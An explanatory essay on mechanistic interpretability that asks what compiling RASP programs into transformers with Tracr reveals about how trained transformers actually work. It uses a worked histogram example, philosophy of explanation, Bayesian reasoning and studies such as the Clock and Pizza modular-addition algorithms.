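# What compiling a program into a transformer shows about how trained transformers work

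## What is a compiled transformer, and what do people infer from it?

A compiled transformer is a neural network whose weights come from a written program instead of from training. The transformer is the architecture behind almost all current large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and computes an output at each position. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers that fill its matrices. These usually come from gradient descent, which starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a body of data. Nobody chooses the algorithm that a trained transformer ends up with, and it can't simply be read from the weights. To make a compiled transformer, a person writes an algorithm as a short program, and software called a compiler works out weights that implement it.

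Researchers use compiled transformers partly to test methods, such as those for circuit discovery, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions. They also use them to explain trained transformers. Someone writes a program for a task that trained transformers do well, compiles it, and concludes that the trained ones probably do the task the same way. How good that conclusion is depends on what the compiler does, which in turn depends on the parts of a transformer it can use.

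### The parts of a transformer

A transformer holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in its input. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer adds to it, and after the last layer an output matrix converts the sum into an answer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it, so it works like shared memory. Because the vector has many dimensions, it can hold many separate items, each along its own direction, and an item stays there until a later layer cancels it.

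An attention head moves information between positions. It first uses a matrix called W_QK to score how well one position's query matches another's key. For each position, a function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head uses these weights to take an average across positions. A second matrix, W_OV, determines which part of each vector enters the average and which direction of the residual stream the result goes to. If x is the table of all the residual vectors, the weights are A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ) and the head's output is A x W_OV. A layer usually has several heads working in parallel.

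After the heads, a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets every negative number in the result to zero, and multiplies by another matrix. If the intermediate vector is long enough, an MLP can approximate practically any function of the vector it receives. It has no access to other positions, so it can use information from them only if a head has already copied that information to the current position.

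### RASP

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) turned this division of labour into a small programming language, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). Recurrent networks, the older architecture for sequences, already had an abstract model in finite automata. Transformers had no equivalent, so they proposed RASP as one.

A RASP program works on two types of object: sequences as long as the input, and tables of true/false values with one row and one column per position. It starts with two sequences, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds everything else from a few basic operations, called primitives. An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, so `indices + 1` on the input "hi" gives 1, 2. In a transformer, an MLP does this. The operation `select` takes two sequences and a condition,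 and produces a table showing which pairs of positions satisfy the condition. `aggregate` takes a table and a sequence of values, and averages the values that each row selects. For example, a row that selects the first two of 10, 20 and 30 gives 15. Together, `select` and `aggregate` describe an attention head, where `select` determines which positions get weight and `aggregate` does the averaging.

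The language leaves out operations that a transformer cannot perform. It has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on what those two positions hold, because an attention head scores positions in pairs. For a program within these limits, Weiss and colleagues could trace which operations depend on the results of others, and so work out how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it. They did not derive the actual weights, which they called "beyond the scope of this work".

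### The histogram, from code to weights

One of their examples is small enough to follow all the way down. The task is to tell each token how often it occurs in the input. On "b a b c" the right answer is 2, 1, 2, 1, since b occurs twice and the other letters once. In RASP the program takes two lines:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same_token)
```

The first line builds a table in which each position selects all positions that hold the same token, including itself. `selector_width` then counts the selected entries in each row. On "b a b c", the rows for the two b's each have two selected entries, and the other rows each have one.

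Counting is the awkward part for an attention head, because a head averages values instead of adding them. Suppose a head at the first b puts equal weight on both b's and fetches the value 1 from each. The average is 1. At the a, there is only a single 1 to average, so the result is also 1, and the output doesn't distinguish a count of two from a count of one.

Adding a start token to the beginning of the sequence gets around this problem. The start token matches nothing in particular and always has the same content. The head spreads its attention equally over the start token and the n matching tokens, so each gets a weight of 1/(1+n). If the start token has the value 1 and every letter has the value 0, the head's output is 1/(1+n), which depends on n. An MLP can then recover n by taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1.

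| Position | Where the head's weight goes | Head output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | start token, both b's | 1/3 | 2 |
| a | start token, a | 1/2 | 1 |
| b | start token, both b's | 1/3 | 2 |
| c | start token, c | 1/2 | 1 |

Weiss and colleagues wrote this trick in RASP. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built it into Tracr, a compiler that produces real weights. In their version, the head computes x = 1/(1+w), where w is the number of selected tokens, and the next MLP computes 1/x − 1 and clears the start token's position. The histogram is the simplest case of this construction.

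Tracr first turns the program into a graph that records which operation feeds which. For the histogram, the graph is a short chain from `tokens` to `hist`.

Next the compiler works out the possible values of each variable. For this it needs a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, say the letters a, b and c and inputs of at most four letters. The count can then only be 1, 2, 3 or 4. (The compiler uses rules of thumb and sometimes lists values that never occur, which does no harm.) The two lines of RASP are correct for inputs of any length, but the compiled network is built only for inputs up to the chosen length.

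Tracr then translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-built blocks. It stores tokens as one-hot vectors, so every possible token has its own direction, with a 1 along that direction and 0 along the others. W_QK implements "the same token" by giving a pair of positions the score 1 if their tokens match and 0 if they don't. An extra term gives the start token the score 1 for every query. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax. At the first b, the start token and both b's therefore score 100, while a and c score 0. After the softmax, a and c each receive less than 10⁻⁴³ of the weight, and the start token and the two b's each receive almost exactly a third. W_OV reads the direction that marks the start token and writes the weighted average, 1/3, into an unused direction.

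The MLP block can only receive 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5, so it doesn't need to compute reciprocals in general. Its first matrix sorts the input into a bucket, and its second maps that bucket to its count.

In other heads, Tracr uses the start token to handle rows of a RASP table that select nothing. A real head cannot reproduce such a row directly, because its softmax weights must add up to 1. Tracr therefore gives the start token a score of 1/2, below a match and above a non-match, so the token receives all the weight when nothing else matches and practically none when something does.

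Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers, placing each operation after everything it depends on. The result is always correct, but it isn't always the smallest possible, because the compiler uses rules of thumb to look for a compact arrangement. The histogram fits into one attention layer and one MLP layer. The same pair of blocks also appears in larger programs. For example, one Tracr program sorts a list of distinct numbers by first counting, for each number, how many numbers in the list are no larger than it. This count gives the number's position in the sorted list, and a second attention layer moves the number there.

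Tracr now gives each variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables and reserved for it in every layer. Up to this stage, the model is in an intermediate language called Craft, which DeepMind describes on Tracr's code page as essentially a small linear-algebra library with named dimensions. In the last step, Tracr drops the names, combines parallel blocks in each layer, and writes out the weight matrices for a standard transformer.

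### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

The result is a working transformer, but it clearly differs from a trained one. Most entries in its weight matrices are zero. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such networks have only hard attention, in which a head divides its attention equally among some positions and gives the others none, and that they contain only the components the program needs. Trained heads often spread their attention unevenly, and a trained network has whatever size its designers chose. Lindner and colleagues also had to leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that standard transformers apply between layers. They note that RASP produces definite outputs, whereas a language model produces a probability for every possible next token.

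The biggest difference is probably that a compiled transformer keeps its variables in separate directions. A Tracr program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x compiles to a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the encoded input, and two hold the variables that the program computes. Trained networks pack far more into the space they have, apparently by storing many features along overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. Separate directions make compiled weights easy to read, for both people and machines. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover RASP code from Tracr's weights, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals.

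Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks a little more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to learn a single matrix that projects the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training penalized wrong outputs and any departure from the compiled network's state at each layer. For the fraction program, 6 dimensions worked about as well as 14. The compressed sorting network sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The compiled network had stored each number's target place as a one-hot vector, and the compressed one seemed to store it as a single quantity. One can fairly call that the same algorithm in a different encoding. Still, gradient descent moved away from the compiled solution even though it could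 adjust only one matrix and the training penalized such departures.

### From "it can" to "it does"

The reasoning from a compiled transformer to a trained one, set out in full, goes like this:

1. Program P computes the behaviour: on every input of interest, its output is the output that the trained transformer gives.
2. P compiles into a transformer, so at least one setting of the weights produces the behaviour by running P.
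3. Therefore a trained transformer with this behaviour runs P.

"Runs P" means that the network has internal states that correspond to the program's intermediate variables and have the same causes and effects. The theory of causal abstraction defines this precisely. If "runs P" meant only "gives the same outputs as P", the conclusion would repeat the first premise. For the histogram program, some state inside the network would have to correspond to the number 1/(1+n).

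Both premises can be beyond dispute, as they are for the histogram, where anyone can check the program and multiply out the matrices. Together they prove that some setting of the weights does the task this way. Step 3 does not follow from them, because it is about another setting, the one that gradient descent happened to reach.

The histogram program shows how the conclusion could fail. Weiss and colleagues give another version for inputs that have no start token, which uses the first letter of the input in its place. One head spreads its weight over the matching letters and the first position. Another head checks whether the first letter is itself a match, and if so the program adds 1 to the count. On "b a b c", the weight on the first position is 1/2 at the second b, which the program converts to 1 and then corrects to 2. At the c the weight is also 1/2, which converts to 1 with no correction.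 This version always gives the same answers as the one-head program, but its internal weights differ. The one-head program has 1/3 at the second b and 1/2 at the c, while this one has 1/2 at both. A transformer with two heads could run either program, and you couldn't tell from its answers which one it was running.

A trained network can also match a program perfectly on the inputs people usually test and differ from it on others. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small transformers on three tasks that compile into one or two layers with a single head: copying a string of a's and b's, swapping the two letters, and reversing the string. The training strings came from a narrow band of lengths, such as 31 to 40 letters. Within the band the networks made few or no mistakes, but just above it error rates quickly approached 100%. In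 copying and swapping, the letters the networks produced were mostly right, and the usual fault was stopping too early. A RASP program can't make that mistake, because its output is always as long as its input. So on these two tasks the networks may well have learned something like the right letter-by-letter rule, together with a dependence on length that the program doesn't have. In reversal even the opening letters were wrong, though the networks had one layer for that task and the RASP program uses two.

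RASP was a theory of what a transformer can represent, which is separate from what it tends to learn. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes short RASP programs as functions that are "easy to represent" for a transformer, then introduces a restricted dialect, RASP-L, to address learning. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) notes that RASP itself admits functions that a transformer could represent in theory but would have difficulty learning.

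The conclusion can still be true in a given case. Weiss and colleagues say that a compiled program is "occasionally" also the solution that training finds, and the histogram with a start token is one of their examples. But they had to train a transformer and inspect its attention to learn this, because compiling a program doesn't show which solution training will find.

### Why the inference appeals

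If the inference were sound, the very hard problem of understanding trained transformers would become much easier. A trained transformer is a large collection of unlabeled numbers, while a RASP program is a few lines long and has named parts. Someone who understands one part, such as the counting step, can reuse it in the next program. Anyone who hopes to explain language models as compositions of known primitives would like those primitives to be the parts of RASP programs.

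Language models now do a fair amount of symbol manipulation by rule, which critics since the 1980s have argued neural networks are unsuited to. For example, a model shown one passive sentence with its logical form can produce the logical form of another. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues wrote a program for tasks of this type, in a language of condition-action rules they devised for the purpose, and compiled it into a somewhat modified transformer. They understand what every connection in it contributes "because we designed the network ourselves". They argue that if trained language models turned out to work this way, it would vindicate the symbolic theory of the mind. Their construction shows how a network could do the task, and they offer it as a source of hypotheses about how trained models actually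 do it, a question they call out of reach for now.

They and Weiss and colleagues both quote the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "what I cannot create, I do not understand". The remark implies that creating something is necessary for understanding it, but people who infer how trained transformers work from compiled ones treat creation as sufficient.

A compiled program can suggest hypotheses about trained transformers. In 2019, researchers noticed that many attention heads in BERT, an early language model, put much of their weight on separator tokens, and guessed that a head does this when it has nothing to contribute. Based on their histogram program, Weiss and colleagues suggested that the separators might instead serve as the neutral position that counting requires. This is a good idea that would be hard to reach without trying to write the program. But an attention map with weight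 on a neutral token cannot show which explanation is right, because Tracr's own networks use the start token in both ways. Some heads use it to count, and others attend to it when they have nothing to contribute.

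## What does a successful compilation prove, and what does it leave open?

A successful compilation proves that some setting of a transformer's weights makes it give the same answer as program P on every input in a stated set. For the compiled histogram, the set is all strings of one to four letters from a, b and c, each preceded by a start token. The transformer has one attention layer with a single head, followed by one MLP layer. These numbers are part of the result, though people tend to leave them out when they repeat it.

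The result also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The head's output for n matches is 1/(1+n), so the outputs for n and n+1 matches differ by 1/((n+1)(n+2)). This difference shrinks from 1/20 between 3 and 4 matches to about 1/10,000 between 99 and 100. In a number format with eight significant binary digits, such as bfloat16, which is common in language models, the outputs for neighbouring counts can start to round to the same number at about 180 matches. A histogram for long inputs therefore needs more precise arithmetic as well as a bigger MLP.

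A program also puts an upper limit on the number of layers and heads that a task requires. Weiss and colleagues tested this by training transformers of exactly the predicted sizes on eight tasks. Their best runs exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and reached 96% on the other. With one layer instead of two, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% on reversal but only from 99.8% to 99.0% on sorting, so the limit for sorting was higher than necessary. The one-layer sorters spread their attention fairly evenly over the whole input. This gives every position the frequency of each letter, from which it can work out which letter belongs there in the sorted string. This method, called bucket sort, is practical when the alphabet is small.

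A construction can also refute a claim that something is impossible, provided the claim is about the same kind of network. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise correctly nested brackets of two types. Weiss and colleagues later wrote a RASP program that handles any number of bracket types with a fixed number of layers and heads. The program disproves the broader claim that transformers can't track nested brackets. It doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem, because in his proof a head attends to a single position, while a RASP head can average over many.

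A compiled program is perhaps most useful as an exact hypothesis about other networks. The histogram program predicts that each position holds 1/(1+n) after the attention layer, where n is the answer at that position. If someone changes this value from 1/3 to 1/4 at the first b of "b a b c", the answer there should go from 2 to 3 and the other answers should stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends predictions of this sort, which specify what an intervention should change and what it should leave alone. It also warns that a network can hold information it doesn't use. For example, because 1/(1+n) is a fixed function of n, a flexible enough classifier could probably read it off the late layers of any network that counts correctly, even if the network counts some other way.

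### What remains open

The proof doesn't show whether training reaches the compiled weights or anything like them. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on a "double histogram" task, where the answer for each token is the number of distinct tokens that occur equally often. When they trained on the answers alone, the best network was 99.6% accurate, but its attention did not fully match the program's. When they added a penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns, the new network was 99.9% accurate and its attention closely resembled the program's. In this experiment, gradient descent found a solution much like the program only when the researchers pushed it there. Even for a task where training usually finds the program, somebody would still have to check each particular network.

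The result may also not carry over to another architecture. Most large language models use causal attention, in which a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Tracr can compile for causal attention, but the same RASP code may then compute something different. The two-line histogram program, for example, gives 1, 1, 2, 1 on "b a b c" instead of 2, 1, 2, 1, because the first b cannot attend to the second. Lindner and colleagues point out that the RASP program for the length of the input fails for the same reason. Layer normalization, which Tracr omits, would also change the head's 1/3 to some other number before it reached the MLP, unless the compiler compensated.

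### How-possibly and how-actually

William Dray (1957), in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, called this kind of result explaining how-possibly. His example is a baseball game on the radio. The announcer describes a fly ball that is about to hit high up on the fence, then reports that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high can't see how, until they learn that the fielder ran up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field. The ladder only removes their reason for thinking the catch was impossible. It doesn't show that the catch had to happen, which would be explaining why-necessarily in Dray's terms.

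Compiling the histogram program shows that a transformer can count with the help of a start token, even though an attention head averages and so seems unable to count. The compilation doesn't show whether a trained network counts this way, and a network that gets no start token would need a different method.

Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), contrasts how-possibly models with how-actually models, which describe the parts and activities that produce the behaviour. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can give the same answers as a person multiplying, but most people don't multiply that way. A programmer can simulate part of the visual system in LISP without supposing that the brain executes LISP operations. Craver also allows for how-plausibly models, which fit the known facts about a system's parts. The compiled histogram is arguably a how-plausibly model of a trained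 transformer of similar shape, rather than just a how-possibly one, because attention heads and MLPs are parts of that transformer, whereas LISP operations are not, as far as anyone knows, parts of the brain.

Craver's main example is a set of equations for the electrical pulse in a nerve cell, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The equation for the sodium current contains the term m³h. Hodgkin and Huxley had in mind a mechanism in which sodium can pass only when three particles in the cell membrane have all moved, each with probability m, and a fourth is not blocking the way, with probability h. The equations predicted the pulse extremely well, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", since quite different equations would probably have done as well. Later researchers proposed a range of molecular mechanisms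 and ruled them out by experiment and theory, until they identified the protein channels that let the ions through. Parts of the equations correspond to features of these channels, which Craver regards as luck. A compiled program could likewise happen to match how a trained network works before anyone has grounds for believing that it does.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan applied the distinction to machine-learning models in 2022. Oh and Jin (2026) use it in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* to criticise a common practice in science. Researchers train a network to predict some phenomenon, explain how the network works, and infer that the explanation also holds for the phenomenon. They can check that the network predicts the phenomenon and that the explanation describes the network. Neither check examines the phenomenon's own structure,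 so even perfect results on both would not justify the inference.

Oh and Jin's argument concerns models of the world, but it also fits compiled transformers well. The trained transformer corresponds to the phenomenon, the compiled one to the predictive network, and the RASP program to the explanation. If both transformers give the same answers, the prediction is perfect. The program describes the compiled transformer exactly, because the compiler built the transformer from it. Compilation thus achieves the ideal that they say is insufficient, without anyone having looked inside the trained transformer.

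### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced a similar problem when comparing computer programs with human thinking. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also compute it by the same steps, built from the same basic operations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a comparable distinction for neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the network's outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states closely match the network's own, layer by layer. A compiled transformer is strongly equivalent to its source program by construction, but matching a trained transformer's outputs shows only that the two are weakly equivalent, and only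 on the inputs compared.

The one-head and two-head histogram programs are weakly equivalent because they always give the same counts. Whether they are strongly equivalent depends on what counts as a basic operation. Both can be written as the same two lines of RASP, because `selector_width` expands into one or two selectors depending on whether there is a start token. Tracr treats `selector_width` as a primitive. The two versions run the same program if counting is a single step, but not if each use of an attention head is a step.

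Anyone who claims that a trained network runs the histogram program therefore has to say how finely they divide the program into steps. If the division is coarse, the only step between the input and the answer is the table of matching tokens, so the claim adds little to the fact that the network counts correctly. If the division is fine, the claim is substantial, because the network must also compute the value 1/(1+n) as an intermediate step. The claim also requires limits on how one may match a program's states to a network's, since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that without them almost any physical system would run almost any program.

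### How much evidence is a compilation?

A compilation can still count as evidence that a trained network runs P, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it is. Let H be the hypothesis that the network runs P, and let C be the finding that P compiles into a transformer of the network's size. If the network runs P, then P certainly fits into a transformer of that size, so C has probability 1, leaving aside faults in the compiler. Let q be the probability that P would compile even if the network does not run it. Then:

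Pr(H given C) = Pr(H) / (Pr(H) + (1 − Pr(H)) × q)

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.20 that the network runs P. If q is 0.9, their credence after the compilation should be 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.9), or about 0.22. If q is 0.1, it should be 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1), or about 0.71.

| Probability that P compiles even if the network does not run it | Credence after the compilation, starting from 0.20 |
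|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 |

The more programs a language can express and compile, the less we learn when one of them compiles. RASP is very expressive, since Weiss and colleagues put no meaningful restriction on its elementwise operations because MLPs are so flexible. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, every task has some program that compiles in principle. For example, there are 120 strings of one to four letters from a, b and c. Four heads can copy the letters of a string to all its positions, and MLPs can then look up the right answer in a table with one entry for each position of each string, 426 in all. The program would compile equally well whether these entries were letter counts or random numbers.

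The table quickly becomes impossibly large as inputs get longer, so a compilation is more informative if P fits into the trained network's layers, heads and dimensions than if the transformer can be any size.

The programmer's choices can also raise q. Someone who writes in RASP from the start and rewrites the program until Tracr accepts it can only end up with a program that compiles. Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk making a similar complaint about models like Hodgkin and Huxley's. Their builders could use any mathematics that gave the right output, so Mauk compared success in building them to "experiments with only one possible outcome".

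Testing more outputs can't show which of two programs a network is running if both programs give the same outputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation's accuracy, which is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true, from its prior probability. The one-head and two-head histogram programs are equally accurate, so even a million correct answers would not change their relative odds. Choosing between them requires a prior reason to prefer one or an observation from inside the network.

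### Why impossibility proofs are stronger

A proof that no transformer of a given size can run P would rule out H for networks of that size, however likely H seemed before. The sorting experiment is a small example. The RASP sorting program needs a second attention layer to move each number to its place, so the one-layer transformers that sorted with 99.0% accuracy were not running this program, even though it compiles and gives the right answers.

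If a compiler fails to find a small enough transformer, or any transformer at all, that doesn't prove none exists. Tracr often uses more layers than a program needs. For example, it compiles the program for the fraction of x's into four layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, and the first and last do nothing. A trained network with fewer layers than Tracr's version might therefore still run the same program.

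Some RASP programs also have to be rewritten before Tracr can compile them. For example, RASP lets a position select all positions that meet either of two conditions, and Weiss and colleagues use this to sort lists with repeated numbers. Tracr doesn't support combining conditions with "or", so Lindner and colleagues break ties by adding to each number a small multiple of its position, then sort the results as distinct numbers.

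An impossibility result lies behind the missing "or". Suppose a head gives a position one point for each condition it meets. A position that meets both conditions scores 2, and one that meets a single condition scores 1. After Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, the softmax gives practically all the weight to the positions that scored 2, although "or" should treat both kinds alike. Lindner and colleagues proved that, except for very special conditions, no other scoring matrix solves the problem if the head reads the variables for the two conditions from separate sets of directions. But the proof covers only a head that works on these variables directly. If an MLP first combines them into pairs, a single head can compute "or", but this requires many more dimensions. The theorem would therefore rule out an "or" in a trained transformer only if one could show that the transformer meets the theorem's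 assumptions.

### The best case for the inference

A defender of the inference can point to P's simplicity and to the architecture that compiled and trained transformers share. P accounts for the behaviour in a few lines, and scientists generally prefer a simple explanation to a complicated one that fits equally well. Its brevity would matter little if P were short only in some arbitrary language, but RASP's primitives are operations that a transformer's parts can perform, so a program that is short in RASP may also take little of a transformer's capacity to implement. If training favours implementations that use little capacity, P deserves a higher prior probability than its rivals. This argument is a good reason to test a short RASP program before more elaborate ones.

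But the argument supports the conclusion that a network runs P only if its measure of simplicity corresponds to what training favours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities in it, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that it isn't clear what counts as an entity, and that a very complex entity counts the same as a simple one.

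Which of two sorting programs is simpler can depend on what we measure. The RASP program is four short lines long and needs two attention layers. Bucket sort needs only one, but its elementwise function must compute the sorted string from the letter totals. Bucket sort is therefore simpler if we count attention layers, but may well be more complicated if we measure the full description of that function. The transformers with one attention layer apparently learned bucket sort. Those with two had enough layers for the RASP program, but their attention did not fully match it.

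The defender also needs evidence that training favours short programs, and of how strongly it does. Even then, parsimony can only raise the prior, and an observation from inside the network could change the credence far more. In the same illustration, suppose someone changes the head's output from 1/3 to 1/4 at the first b to see whether the answer there goes from 2 to 3. Suppose also that the answer changes this way with probability 0.95 if the network runs the histogram program and 0.05 if it doesn't. Seeing the change would then raise the credence from 0.22 to about 0.84.

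## How many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour?

Inferring how a trained transformer works from a compiled one fails whenever the trained one reaches the same answers with a different program. The risk depends on how many other programs can do the task and how many of them training actually produces. Philosophers have discussed a closely related question since the 1960s as multiple realizability, the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same state or behaviour.

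Hilary Putnam used the idea in 1967 to attack the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. On that theory, all hungry creatures must share a particular brain state. But octopuses presumably get hungry, and their brains have a very different structure from ours. Putnam concluded that hunger is more likely a functional state, defined by its causes and effects rather than by what it consists of. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that something similar holds for most sciences outside physics. Economists, for example, generalize about monetary exchange, and people can pay with shell beads, banknotes or cheques. These have so little in common physically that no law of physics could replace the economists' generalizations.

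In neural networks, the term covers two facts with very different consequences for the inference. Different algorithms can compute the same function, as the one-head and two-head histogram programs do. Different weights can also implement the same algorithm. For example, an MLP's intermediate vector might have 512 entries, usually called neurons. Swapping two neurons, along with the weights into and out of them, changes the matrices but not the computation. The neurons can be ordered in 512! ways, a number with 1,167 digits, so a single algorithm can have at least that many sets of weights.

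The conclusion that a trained network works the same way as a compiled one is false only if the two run different algorithms. Reordering the neurons in a network that runs the histogram program, for example, doesn't change the program. Differences in weights do make the conclusion harder to check, because a trained network's matrices will almost never match the compiled ones entry by entry, even if both networks run the same program.

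### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is probably the most closely studied case. It means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, three hours after ten is one because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with modulus 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs.

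After training, the embeddings, which are the vectors that encode the numbers, often lay on circles. On one such circle, the number a is at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers go round in order like the hours on a clock. If k is 17, each number is 17/59 of a turn past the one before.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier taken apart a transformer trained on modular addition and concluded that it adds the two angles. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Clock. It uses the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine, to find the point on the circle that belongs to a+b. It then gives every possible answer c a score, or logit:

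cos(w(a+b−c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input.

The other algorithm, called the Pizza, doesn't need that multiplication. It takes the midpoint between the two embeddings, which lies inside the circle, and doubles the midpoint's angle. On a clock with 30 degrees to the hour, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, so their midpoint is at 210 degrees. Twice 210 is 420, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This is correct, since 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. An MLP can approximately double the angle by using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

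The midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart. On the ordinary clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have the centre as their midpoint, although one adds up to 8 and the other to 10, so the Pizza can't distinguish them. In the formula for the score, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with modulus 59, frequency 1 and a−b = 29, the factor is only about 0.027. The right answer still has the highest score, but its lead is so small that a slight error elsewhere in the network could erase it.

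Trained networks compensate for this by using several circles. One Pizza network relied mainly on circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For a−b = 29, the factors on these circles are about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, so the circles with frequencies 17 and 44 can make up for the one with frequency 3. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for all three. The network also had three helper circles, on which the factor is −cos(w(a−b)), which is close to 1 for pairs that are nearly opposite on the main circle. With all six circles, accuracy returned to 100%. A Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

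### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared networks that had all reached perfect accuracy. The answers couldn't show which algorithm a network used, so they used two other measures. One, called distance irrelevance, is based on the score a network gives the right answer. This score depends on a−b in the Pizza but not in the Clock. They divided the average spread of the scores among pairs with the same difference by the spread over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for their example of a Pizza and 0.85 for their example of a Clock.

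The other measure compares how nudging the embedding of a changes an answer's score with how nudging the embedding of b changes it. The two effects are the same in the Pizza, because only the sum of the embeddings matters, but they generally differ in the Clock. Their similarity was 99.37% in the Pizza network and 33.36% in the Clock network. As a further check, Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network and compared all its scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%.

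Scores are part of a network's output, so someone who can see them might recognize the algorithm without looking inside the network. This doesn't help much when comparing the network with a RASP program, which outputs only an answer.

The design of the attention layer largely determined which algorithm the network learned. In the Pizza example, all attention weights were fixed and equal, so the head could only add the embeddings together. The Clock example used ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that mixed the two, with the share of ordinary attention ranging from 0 to 1. Across these networks, the learned algorithm changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share increased. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share. They attribute this to extra width helping the linear layers more than it helps attention.

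So someone who compiled the Clock and inferred that trained networks use it would have been right about some networks and wrong about others, even though all of them learned from the same kind of data and gave the same answers. The standard transformer has ordinary attention, which favours the Clock, and this suggests that the inference should always name an architecture. But the Clock and the Pizza were far from the only algorithms Zhong and colleagues found. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two, three or four layers. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left open how these networks add.

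### Two ways of following a shuffle

Language models can also differ in this way. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained transformer language models, some already pretrained on ordinary text, to track the order of a row of objects. The model reads a sequence of rearrangements and has to give the resulting order after each one. Five objects have 120 possible orders.

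The obvious program applies the rearrangements one at a time. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a transformer would need about a hundred layers for a hundred rearrangements. Theorists trying to show what transformers can do had already devised a faster program. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so one layer can combine neighbours into pairs, the next can combine pairs into fours, and so on. Eight rearrangements then take three layers, and a hundred take seven. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

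Li and colleagues found that some of their models learned something very like it. The others learned a variant that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had proposed before. These models first compute whether the overall rearrangement amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which is easy to do in a few layers and rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. They then work out the rest by combining rearrangements in pairs. The researchers found no evidence of models that applied the rearrangements one at a time or did the whole job in a fixed number of layers.

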